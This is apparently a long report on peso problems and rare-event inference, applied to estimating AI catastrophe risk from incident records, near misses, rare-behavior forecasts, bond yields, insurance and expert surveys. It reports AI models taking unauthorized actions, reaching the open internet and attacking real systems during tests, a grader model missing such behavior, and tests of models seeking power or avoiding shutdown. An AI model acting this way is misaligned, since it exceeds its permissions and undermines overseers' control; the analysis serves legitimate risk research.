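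A three-month rate should equal the average of the one-month rates that traders expect over those three months, plus a premium. Suppose traders expect a rate of 15 percent next month if the policy continues and 9 percent if it ends. If they think there is a 26 percent chance that it ends, their forecast is 13.4 percent, which will look too low in every month that the policy survives.

Lewis estimated how interest rates behaved under each policy, taking the old policy's pattern from the years before October 1979 and after September 1982. Lewis then looked for the probability of a policy change that would reconcile those patterns with three-month rates. The first estimates were impossible for probabilities, at around −2 for a change within one month and almost 2 for a change within two. Lewis then assumed that traders did not expect the Federal Reserve to change policy and change back within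 two months, and that the chance of a change was the same in each month. These assumptions gave reasonable estimates of 26 to 29 percent within one month and 45 to 50 percent within two. When Lewis let the probability vary, it ranged from 4 percent in the spring of 1980 to 48 percent in the summer of 1981, when rates were at record levels.

These figures support the idea that traders expected a change, but make it unlikely that they had the probability right. If the chance had been 26 percent a month, the policy would have had about a one in 51,000 chance of lasting three years. Even at 15 percent, it would have had only a 0.3 percent chance. Traders were probably too confident that the Federal Reserve would give in, so part of the puzzle is probably a forecasting mistake and not a peso problem. Lewis found that the expected change lowered returns on three-month deposits considerably, but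 did not calculate what share of the anomaly it explained.

Graciela Kaminsky applied a similar approach to the dollar-pound exchange rate from 1976 to 1987, when it moved in long upward and downward swings. She concluded that investors who were unsure when a swing would end could make biased forecasts without being irrational. Geert Bekaert, Robert Hodrick and David Marshall addressed the shortage of regime changes by combining short-term interest rates from seven countries. They suggested that high rates had been rarer in the American sample than investors had reasonably expected. Allowing for this considerably weakened the evidence against the standard theory of long-term rates, but to explain the rest they also needed a risk premium that varied moderately over time.

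In *Peso Problems and Heterogeneous Trading*, Evans and Lewis (1992) found that some returns on currencies and bonds contained permanent shocks, which ordinary risk premiums should not produce. Either a peso problem or a group of traders who always expect prices to return to an earlier level could explain these shocks. Evans and Lewis rejected a model in which such traders had a constant influence, but they could not use the data to distinguish a peso problem from traders whose influence changes over time.

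### The inflation of 2021

Forecasters can also have too few disasters in their data. Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, studied why so few people predicted the rise in American inflation in 2021. Monthly inflation that year averaged an annual rate of 6.93 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to data from 1960 to 2020 predicted about 3.5 percent. Professional forecasters in a leading survey predicted an average of 3.89 percent, even though they updated their figures during the year.

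Unlike traders in peso futures, these forecasters gave the rare regime too little weight, so their large errors came when it arrived rather than before. This happened because a model that treats all months equally estimates something close to an average over regimes, weighted by how long each one lasted. The high inflation of 1973 to 1980 filled only eight of the 61 years, so the calm years dominated the estimate.

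A regime-switching model doesn't solve the problem, even though it has separate parameters for high inflation, because it estimates which regime is in force from recent data. In December 2020 those data were calm, so the model gave the high-inflation regime a negligible probability.

To correct the standard model's forecasts, Stevanović decided in advance which past episode the coming year would resemble. One version took the errors the standard model would have made from February 1978 to January 1979 and added them to its forecasts for 2021, which raised the average forecast to 6.83 percent. Another version refitted the model to data from 1973 to 1980 alone, and a third gave more weight to months in which oil prices had been changing at about the same pace as in December 2020. These last two versions came much closer to actual inflation than the standard model did.

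Some households seem to have made the same adjustment from memory. In February 2021, before the largest price rises, Americans over 60 expected 4 percent inflation, and those under 40 expected 3 percent. By the middle of the year the older group expected nearly 6 percent, while the younger group's forecast never reached 5 percent. The older group was partly right out of habit, since it had also given higher forecasts before 2020, when inflation was low and those forecasts were less accurate.

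The same doubt applies to the statistical remedy. Stevanović points out that supply chains were under extreme pressure and oil prices were rising by December 2020, and reports having used the 1970s comparison for forecasts in May 2021. But the published test covers one episode whose outcome was already known. The error of 0.1 points is partly luck, and a forecaster who used the 1970s comparison whenever oil prices jumped might have raised several false alarms.

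### What each method has to assume

To turn an option price into a probability, a researcher must know how much a dollar is worth in the crash. Backus and colleagues derived this from a constant γ. They also assumed that each year's growth is independent of the last and that share returns move in step with consumption. Anyone who uses option prices must also assume that the seller will be able to pay. Insurance against a disaster that would bankrupt the insurer is worth little, so its price can be low even when buyers think the disaster is likely.

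Comparing the returns on hedged and unhedged trades gives an estimate of the size of the loss without separate estimates of the disaster's probability or the value of a dollar in the disaster, because those two terms cancel. The method still assumes that options are fairly priced and that the same event, or at least the same average over events, explains the returns on both trades.

Regime-switching models and Stevanović's reweighting don't require option prices, but the researcher has to assume that the feared regime will resemble one that has already occurred, in the same country or in another. For the peso, a researcher could have used the devaluation of April 1954, when the Mexican government changed the exchange rate from 8.65 to 12.5 pesos to the dollar and the peso lost 31 percent of its value. An economist in 1975 who expected the next devaluation to be the same size would have read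 the 2.6 percent discount as about an 8 percent chance of devaluation each year, close to the 7 percent estimated with hindsight.

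## What AI incident records without a catastrophe can support

The peso had been devalued before, in 1954, but there has never been a global AI catastrophe, meaning an event in which AI systems kill a large share of humanity or permanently take control away from people. The record of smaller AI failures is growing, and some people conclude from it that the risk of a catastrophe must be low.

### What the records contain

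The AI Incident Database, a public list of harms involving AI, had reached incident number 1828 by mid-November 2026. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly played a part in harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. The editors record public allegations without ruling on whether they are true. A risk counts as an incident only once it has materialized in a particular event, as McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explained in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*.

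The editors added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) put 27 under scams and impersonation, 25 under political influence, 19 under errors in legal filings and other formal records, and 11 under agents and cybersecurity. The most serious entries involve deaths. One is an American strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part. Others are suicides and killings that followed conversations with chatbots.

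The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 19,565 entries in early December 2026, more than ten times as many. Much of the difference comes from its inclusion rules. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, software collects news stories from around the world and language models sort them. The monitor includes "hazards", which could plausibly lead to harm but have not done so. One hazard listed on 2 December was a set of interviews in which Elon Musk warned that AI might cause human extinction. The total can therefore rise because people are talking about a catastrophe. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) includes a separate draft definition of an "AI disaster", which ranks above a serious incident.

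AI developers have also begun to publish their own cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 incidents that OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October in which its models ignored instructions or took unauthorized actions. OpenAI rated two of the latest four "critical". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that more disclosures would follow but that none would be as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*).

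Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described unintended actions by its Claude models on real websites and called their impact minimal. In an assessment of some earlier incidents, where models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic wrote that the behavior was misaligned but narrow in scope and unlikely to arise in ordinary use. In both cases, Anthropic was judging the severity of its own models' actions and had a commercial interest in the answer.

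### From a calm record to a low risk

The argument that the record shows a low risk needs five premises:

1. People have used AI systems an enormous number of times.
2. A catastrophe could have happened on each of those occasions.
3. The occasions were independent of one another.
4. The chance of a catastrophe on each occasion will stay about the same.
5. People would have noticed a catastrophe, and there has not been one.

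People reason the same way about elevators, usually with good reason. But even if all five premises were true of AI, they would support a weaker conclusion than you might expect from the huge number of uses.

Suppose people have a billion conversations with AI systems every day, and a year passes without a catastrophe. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 8 in a trillion on the risk per conversation. If the risk were at that bound, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next year's 365 billion conversations would be 95 percent. Counting conversations instead of years makes the risk look tiny but doesn't change the risk for next year. As with Littlewood and Strigini's software, the useful comparison is between past and future exposure, and for AI, future exposure is growing.

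If we count years instead, the bound depends on when we start. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the four years since then without a catastrophe give an upper bound of 53 percent a year. Starting in 1956, when a summer workshop established AI as a field of research, gives 70 years and a bound of 4.2 percent. The longer record is no more informative, because a chess program from the 1960s could not have caused a global catastrophe. The 53 percent bound is high because four years are too few to rule out much, not because there is evidence that the risk is high.

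### Which uses count as trials?

The same doubt applies to most uses of AI today. A chatbot that corrects the grammar of an email has no opportunity to cause a catastrophe, so its good behavior is weak evidence of what a more powerful system would do if it had one. Similarly, the emergency shutdown system in a nuclear reactor had only two trials in 50 years.

The risk of an AI catastrophe is the chance that some AI system is able to cause one, multiplied by the chance that it does so if it is able. If no system has been able to, the record would contain no catastrophe, however high the second chance was. As with the peso discount, the record limits only the product, so we cannot tell from it whether AI systems have caused no catastrophe because they are safe or because they are not capable enough to cause one.

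Airlines measure exposure directly, in passenger miles. According to the AI Incident Database, air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, but the database has no comparable measure of how much people use AI. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the number of AI incidents in the database grew by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, while the OECD found that incidents had declined as a share of all AI news. These findings can both be true, but neither gives the rate of incidents per use. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also tracks shares of coverage, across 14 themes, and these shares measure what journalists write about.

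Developers can do better, because they keep records of what their models do. Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation records by July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes a much larger search, which found four cases of models reaching the open internet and acting against real systems.

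Four cases in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in 120 million, while four in 141,000 would be one in 35,000. Neither is a good estimate of the risk, because all four came from tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. The most relevant denominator is the number of tests with that error, which is probably far smaller than either total.

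### Copies, new models and late discoveries

The four cases also show why AI trials are seldom independent. One mistake in a testing environment affected several models. Millions of people may use copies of a single model at once, and every copy shares any dangerous flaw in that model. Knight and Leveson found that even separately written programs tended to fail on the same inputs, and copies of one program have much more in common.

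If such a flaw would lead to a catastrophe soon after a model's release, the number of trials is closer to the number of models than to the number of conversations. Thirty major models without a catastrophe would give an upper bound of about 10 percent on the probability of a catastrophe from the next one. Heavy use of one model is good evidence about that model under the conditions in which people have used it, but much weaker evidence about its successor.

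Constant risk is the hardest premise to defend, because developers keep making models more capable and giving them more freedom to act. If the risk doubles every year, the risks of all the past years add up to roughly the risk of the next year. The upper bound for next year then stays at about 95 percent, the same as after a single calm year, however many years pass without a catastrophe. Nobody knows that the risk is doubling, and nobody can tell from a calm record whether it is rising or falling. Better safeguards may be reducing it. OpenAI responded to its incidents by cutting models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and by extending its monitoring.

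The last premise is the strongest. People would notice a global catastrophe, although they might disagree about whether AI had caused it, particularly if it were a war or an epidemic. Smaller failures are much easier to miss. In October, OpenAI disclosed four incidents from June, three of which it had not learned of until August or September. In one of the four, a model that graded another model's work did not consistently flag the unauthorized behavior.

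Counts of smaller failures also depend on how hard people look. The database grew by 108 incidents in the three months to January 2026 and by 109 in the three months to April, according to Atherton's earlier roundups, before the jump to 148. Some of the 148 came from Kosovo, where Atherton had noticed reports of fake videos around an election and then searched the local press for older cases. Atherton warned readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

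### Self-driving cars

Counting works much better for self-driving cars, though researchers at first doubted it would. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far such cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. About 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles of driving in the United States. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

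A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Some comparisons would require hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in that calculation. It did so mostly by running a taxi service, so the public bore the risk while the evidence accumulated, as airline passengers do. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

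| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82 percent fewer |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95 percent fewer |

Three crashes is a small number, but even the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number, about nine, would still be 85 percent below the human figure.

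Deaths are harder to compare. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. If Waymo's true rate were the same, it would still have had a 5 percent chance of no deaths and a 20 percent chance of one or none. Waymo does not report deaths separately, and says it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference.

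These comparisons are possible because Waymo knows how many miles its cars have driven, and a federal order requires it to report even minor crashes. Police records from the same counties provide a benchmark, which Waymo adjusts to reflect the areas where its cars drive most. Crashes also mostly happen one at a time, so hundreds of crashes are close to hundreds of separate observations.

The method has weaknesses, but none seems large enough to explain a gap of 82 percent. About 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo has to estimate them. Waymo also combines data from many versions of its software, so the average may not describe the latest version. The results don't cover freeways or cities with much snow.

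The AI Incident Database gives a very different impression of the same company. At least six of the incidents added between May and July 2026 involved Waymo cars, including one that entered a flooded road and one that obstructed an ambulance. Without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven, a list of failures can make a technology look more dangerous than it is. The absence of a catastrophe from the list can have the opposite effect.

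People can learn from road deaths because each crash kills only a few people, and others can study it. If Waymo's cars had been more dangerous than human drivers, regulators could have taken them off the road after a few dozen injuries. But the first global catastrophe might leave nobody to learn from it, or no way to undo the damage, so people have to make their most important decisions before one has happened.

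### How far the comparison with the peso goes

The peso problem has a close counterpart in AI, but several of its parts are missing:

| Finance | AI | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Peso event | A global catastrophe caused by AI | Well, but there are no past examples |
| Event-free sample | The incident records so far | Well |
| Regime | A period in which AI systems have certain abilities | Partly, since old regimes are unlikely to return |
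| Forward rate | Public warnings and forecasts | Poorly |
| Forecast error | A warning followed by another calm year | Partly, since few warnings state a probability and a date |
| Risk premium | Spending on safety beyond the average loss it prevents | Partly, since the spending also changes the risk |
| Records from other countries | None | Not at all |

The most serious gap in AI incident records is that they have no equivalent of the forward rate. Economists could suspect a peso problem before 1976 because the forward rate already reflected the risk of devaluation. A trader who exaggerated that risk and sold pesos forward lost money in every calm year. Someone who exaggerates the danger of AI may lose some reputation but may also gain attention, and someone who dismisses it may have AI products to sell. Neither faces a comparable penalty for misjudging the probability.

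Without that discipline, when calm years follow a series of warnings, the people giving the warnings may have the probability right and the sample may be too short, or they may be exaggerating. The calm years look the same in both cases, as they did for currency traders. If experts put the risk at 5 percent a year and are right, four calm years still have an 81 percent chance. If the true risk is a hundredth of that, four calm years are almost certain. So if AI has a peso problem, the calm years so far do not refute the warnings, but the peso problem is not evidence for the warnings either.

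Barro could make up for a calm American record by studying 35 countries, and van Binsbergen and colleagues used 55. A global catastrophe would strike every country at once, so there is only one history to study. Researchers could pool smaller disasters, such as blackouts caused by AI systems in different countries, but they would have to extrapolate to a much larger event. Wang and Xiao's work on missing wartime data shows that such extrapolation is fragile even with many recorded disasters.

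Lewis could work around the lack of a current example because traders expected the Federal Reserve to return to its old policy, which was on record. The regime that people fear in AI would be new. Data on 2023 models describe systems that could do much less, and nobody expects developers to go back to them.

The AI case also differs because people can change the risk they are estimating. Traders' worry could hardly make a currency peg safer, but developers, regulators and users can take precautions against AI failures. Those precautions may be part of the reason no catastrophe has happened. If so, a government that relaxed them because nothing had gone wrong would increase the risk. But the lack of a catastrophe doesn't show that the precautions work, since it could also have followed useless ones.

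### What the calm years count against

A record without a catastrophe is still evidence, and it is strong evidence against some predictions. Suppose that in late 2022 one person put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 50 percent a year and another put it at 1 percent. Four years without a catastrophe had a 6 percent chance under the first view and a 96 percent chance under the second, so they favor the lower figure by about 15 to 1. The same four years favor 1 percent over 5 percent by only 1.2 to 1. The record is a good reason to distrust anyone who thought catastrophe was imminent, but it is weak evidence against more moderate estimates.

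A feared event may also not happen because the fear was mistaken. The traders Lewis studied were probably too sure that the Federal Reserve would give in, and a short sample does little to excuse them. It would do just as little to excuse someone who had predicted every year since 2022 that an AI catastrophe would happen within months.

This test can't be applied to a prediction that always places the danger in the next generation of models, because no calm year can count against it. Such a prediction has the same fault as the dark matter in asset pricing. Its proponents can avoid this by saying in advance which abilities would make a catastrophe possible, and how likely one would be within a given time after models acquired them. Calm years after that point would then be evidence of safety.

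The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a fuller case against treating AI as an exceptional danger in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations are slow to adopt new methods, especially where mistakes could be dangerous. They also expect people to stay in control of it. If they are right, most failures should be small enough to survive and correct, and the record would become more informative every year, as it has for self-driving cars.

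The disclosures of 2026 partly fit this view, since the harm was limited and the companies changed their practices afterward. But several of OpenAI's cases, and all four that Anthropic found in its search, arose while the companies were developing or testing models. Slow adoption by hospitals or banks does not protect against a model that reaches outside systems before anyone has adopted it. The case for learning from experience therefore depends partly on how dangerous a model can be before its release, which adoption data do not measure.

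### Deciding before the evidence arrives

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes the resulting problem for governments as an "evidence dilemma": AI is changing quickly, while evidence about its risks is slow to appear. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* says that governments cannot always wait for perfect evidence, but that acting on too little is also risky. Waiting can mean that a rule arrives after the disaster it was meant to prevent, while acting early can produce a costly or useless rule if the fear behind it was mistaken.

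A calm record cannot resolve the dilemma. Suppose a precaution costs 1 a year and would entirely prevent a catastrophe that would cost 1,000. The precaution is worth buying if the risk is above 0.1 percent a year. It would take about 3,000 calm years to show from the record alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the risk is below that level.

The same calculation could justify a precaution against almost any imagined disaster if the imagined loss were large enough. Supporters of the precaution therefore need a reason to think the risk is above 0.1 percent, such as experiments on how models behave or an account of how the catastrophe would happen. Opponents need a reason to think the risk is lower, and the lack of a catastrophe since 2022 is not enough.

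Better reporting would make counts of ordinary failures more complete. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) considers when governments should make reports mandatory, when voluntary channels might work better, and how to include near misses. After an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health website in June 2026, the prime minister announced a regulator that would require companies to report incidents rapidly, according to an entry in the OECD monitor. To turn incident counts into rates, companies would also have to report how often their systems run, with what abilities and how much freedom to act.

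## Near misses, prices and forecasts as evidence of AI catastrophe risk

Nuclear regulators also have to judge the risk of an accident that almost never happens. In 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began studying events that could have severely damaged a reactor's core but did not. AI has near misses too, and researchers have looked for other signs of danger in small-scale tests, market prices and expert forecasts.

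### Accidents that almost happened

The NRC calls an event a precursor if it had at least a one-in-a-million chance of leading to core damage. Analysts calculate that chance by taking the failures that occurred and using a model of the plant to find the probability of the other failures needed for an accident (NRC 1999). Adding up these probabilities gives the number of accidents to expect over the period of operation studied. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the main aim of this analysis was always to measure the risk from all American plants together, rather than from any single one.

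Suppose 100 reactors run for ten years without core damage. The rule of three gives an upper bound of one accident in about 333 reactor-years. During that time, outside power fails 20 times. A reactor then needs at least one of its two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 20, so the chance of losing both is one in 400. On four other occasions a stuck valve drains cooling water, and the emergency pumps that replace it fail one time in 200. The expected number of accidents is

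20 × 1/400 + 4 × 1/200 = 0.07,

or one in about 14,000 reactor-years. That is more than 40 times lower than the bound. The improvement comes from knowing how often generators and pumps fail, which operators can learn by testing them.

The result depends on the model of the plant. If one power failure in 50 came with a flood that disabled both generators, the expected number of accidents would rise from 0.07 to 0.47. A tsunami disabled backup generators in this way at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The sum can also count the same danger twice. In 20 power failures, the assumed failure rate predicts that a generator will fail to start about twice. If this happens in two separate events, an analyst will raise the chance of an accident in each of them from one in 400 to one in 20. The contribution from power failures then nearly triples, from 0.05 to 0.145, even though the generators failed about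 as often as predicted.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the NRC evaluated 63,005 events and conditions between 1969 and 2005, and that 262 passed the one-in-a-million threshold. Of those, 26 had more than a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to an accident, and three, including a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, had more than a one-in-ten chance. Even if every event is given the lowest probability in its range, the expected number of accidents is about 0.36, and those three events account for 0.3 of it. As with Barro's disasters, a few extreme cases account for most of the total.

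An analyst would need three things to do the same for AI: reliable reports of near misses, a list of the ways they could lead to catastrophe, and a probability for each step that did not happen. The nuclear program gets its reports from plant operators, who filed 165 in 2024. The NRC selected 24 of them for full analysis (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). AI companies have disclosed some near misses, but the probabilities are harder to get. OpenAI rated two of its incidents "critical", but that is a severity rating, not an estimate of how likely they were to end in catastrophe.

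Suppose that in each of the four cases where Anthropic's models reached the open internet during tests, a catastrophe would have required three more steps: pursuing a seriously harmful goal, avoiding detection and defeating attempts to shut the model down. If each step had a 1 percent chance, the four cases together would amount to 0.000004 expected catastrophes; at 50 percent, they would amount to 0.5. Engineers have no equivalent of a generator's test history to narrow this range. The calculation also assumes the steps are independent, but they are unlikely to be, since a model capable enough to avoid detection would probably be better at resisting shutdown.

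These near misses still provide evidence about the first step. Anyone who had assumed that models could not get out of a test environment should now think a catastrophe more likely. How much more likely depends on the later steps, and the four cases provide almost no evidence about those.

### From a small test to a large deployment

The probability of dangerous behavior is much easier to measure when the behavior consists of a single answer. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model might refuse the same dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. A test with one answer per question would probably record only a refusal.

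In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability, p, that each question would lead a language model to give a harmful answer. They usually calculated p from the probabilities the model assigned to particular words, and sometimes estimated it by collecting hundreds of answers to the same question. Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few questions with the highest p, so they studied how the highest p grows as people ask more questions.

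Their method uses the ten highest values of p in a small test. It fits a straight line between −log(−log p) and the logarithm of the number of questions needed to find a value that high, then extends the line to larger numbers. This means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. If the factor is one half, for example, the results might look like this:

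| Number of questions | −ln p for the worst question | Chance of a harmful answer to it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1 in 150 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 1 in 12 |
| 100,000 | 1.25 | 1 in 3.5 |

A developer who tested 1,000 questions once each might easily see no harmful answers, yet could predict that a deployment with 100,000 questions would include one that draws a harmful answer more than a quarter of the time.

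Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the highest p among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 percent were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside that range must often have been off by a factor of thousands. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the questions.

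They also used multiple-choice questions and 100,000 sets of background instructions to test whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. When the small test had found no set of instructions that made the model favor the bad option, the forecasts of that option's highest probability were off by 0.14 on average, modestly better than the simpler method's 0.18. A model may also behave differently when it can really act than when it answers such questions.

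Asking a model the same question thousands of times comes closer than any other method to solving the peso problem for AI. It lets developers measure a danger before it has caused any incident, whereas economists could not rerun 1975 to see how often the peso would have collapsed.

However, the method can predict how often a failure will recur only if researchers have thought to measure it and know how to recognize it. It also assumes that people will ask the same sorts of questions after release as in the test, though attackers change their approach when something fails. The experiments covered increases of up to three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test questions to a billion real ones is an increase of six. Finally, a global catastrophe would probably involve a long series of actions and responses from people and other systems, and nobody can rerun such a series thousands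 of times.

### Interest rates

If many investors expected AI to transform or destroy the world, their beliefs should affect what they pay for ordinary assets. In a 2023 essay, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that the best place to look was long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In the standard model,

real interest rate = ρ + γ × g,

where g is the expected growth of consumption, γ is the same as in Barro's model, and ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, partly because they might not live to see it. If ρ is 1 percent and γ is 1, raising expected growth from 2 to 30 percent raises the interest rate from 3 to 31 percent, because people who expect to be rich have little reason to save. They also have little reason to save if they expect to be dead. A 1 percent yearly chance of human extinction therefore adds about 1 percentage point to the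 rate.

At the end of 2022, the American government could borrow for 30 years at a real rate of 1.6 percent. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or the market was badly wrong. They showed that in four countries, higher real rates had tended to precede faster growth. For the effect of extinction risk, they had to rely on evidence about individuals. In Malawi, for instance, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment increased their life expectancy.

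One difficulty is that the risk of a disaster people would survive lowers interest rates, whereas the risk of extinction raises them. Chow and colleagues acknowledged this. In models of rare disasters, rates fall because fear makes people want safe savings. With a γ of 4, a 0.15 percent yearly chance of a disaster that cuts consumption by 40 percent lowers the rate by about 1 percentage point, which would roughly cancel the effect of a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction. An unchanged interest rate is therefore compatible with either no fear of AI or a great deal of it.

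It is also hard to profit from predicting extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect. Chow and colleagues answered that a worried person can borrow cheaply and spend the money now, or bet that rates will rise as other investors become worried too. But the bet pays off only if those investors become worried soon enough. If the real rate on a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end first falls by a percentage point, the bond's price rises by about a third. A trader who has bet against it may run out of money before rates rise.

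Traders may also not have thought about the question. Commenters on *AGI and the EMH*, a copy of the essay posted on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about what that would mean. One view was that a market in which nobody has analyzed AI cannot be efficient. Another was that traders may ignore the subject because they see no practical way to profit from it, in which case the price can stay wrong.

Real rates have risen since then, but apparently for other reasons. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that many estimates of the long-run American real rate have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. Yet four such estimates each fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points over the three-day periods around major AI releases. News about government deficits explained at most about a fifth of the overall rise, and they called the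 rest a puzzle. PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates?* similarly reports that a long-term real rate rose by about 1 point after January 2023 but fell by a total of about 1 point on 43 days when companies released AI models. Someone who followed the essay's advice and bet on higher rates could have made money without being right about AI.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied 30 AI release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. At some maturities, government bond yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Yields hardly changed around the other 13. The difference suggests that bond investors were responding to news about AI. In the standard model, though,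 news that general AI will arrive sooner should raise rates.

If the model is right, the average AI release lowered investors' expectations of annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to nearly 3 percentage points. It is hard to believe that investors started with an estimate that high and lowered it because of impressive new AI models.

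Andrews and Farboodi checked this by comparing ordinary government bonds with inflation-linked ones that fall due on the same day. Both would be worthless after extinction, so a change in the chance of extinction should not affect the ratio of their prices. The ratio did change for long-term bonds, so beliefs about extinction cannot be the whole explanation.

Economists have proposed several others. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In models of this type, AI moves wealth toward people who own risky assets, while those who buy safe bonds may become poorer. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* also questions whether investors have become more pessimistic about growth. It argues that faster growth would improve the government's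 finances and make its debt safer, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against an American default. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, reports more ordinary effects. Spending on data centers pushes rates up, but lower investment in housing has offset this for now.

Interest rates may therefore contain information about AI that the incident record lacks, but nobody can yet extract a probability of catastrophe from them. Economists knew that fear of a devaluation would lower the peso's forward rate, but they disagree about whether fear of an AI catastrophe would raise or lower interest rates.

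### Insurance and limited liability

Insurance would be a more direct source, since the price of a policy depends on how likely the insurer thinks a loss is. But insurers have been moving away from covering AI. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to any system that is trained on data and can create text, images, audio, video or code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. One of them removes cover for injury and property damage. By July, a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) had seen more and more insurers apply to use them. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) says that the insurer Berkley has written an "absolute"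 AI exclusion, but that cyber or property policies may still cover some losses.

These exclusions are weak evidence about catastrophe. An insurer may refuse a risk because it is high, because nobody can estimate it, or because one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. The exclusions also apply to ordinary business policies, which mostly concern much smaller losses. They do show that some insurers would rather not set a price, and without a price researchers have nothing to convert into a probability.

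Even if an insurance policy covered AI catastrophes, its price would be little evidence about the risk of the largest ones. If the policy paid at most $1 billion, its price would depend on the chance of losses reaching $1 billion, and it would cost the same whether the worst case was $2 billion or $20 trillion. Raising the limit would not help beyond the point where the insurer would go bankrupt.

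Share prices have the same problem because of limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. Suppose an AI company is worth $500 billion and has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion a year, but shareholders' expected loss is only $5 billion. If the company is also likely to be very profitable, its shares could be expensive even though it does far more harm than good on average. A high share price is therefore no evidence that investors think a catastrophe is unlikely.

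### Asking forecasters

Researchers can also simply ask people for probabilities. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced with 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere, answers a new set of questions in each round. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the round held in May and June 2026. It defined a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years, and asked how likely AI was to cause one. These were the median answers from experts:

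| By the end of | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08 percent | 1 percent |
| 2050 | 1 percent | 5 percent |
| 2100 | 2 percent | 10 percent |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts thought a smaller disaster much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, put the chance at 70 percent, and the public put it at 35 percent.

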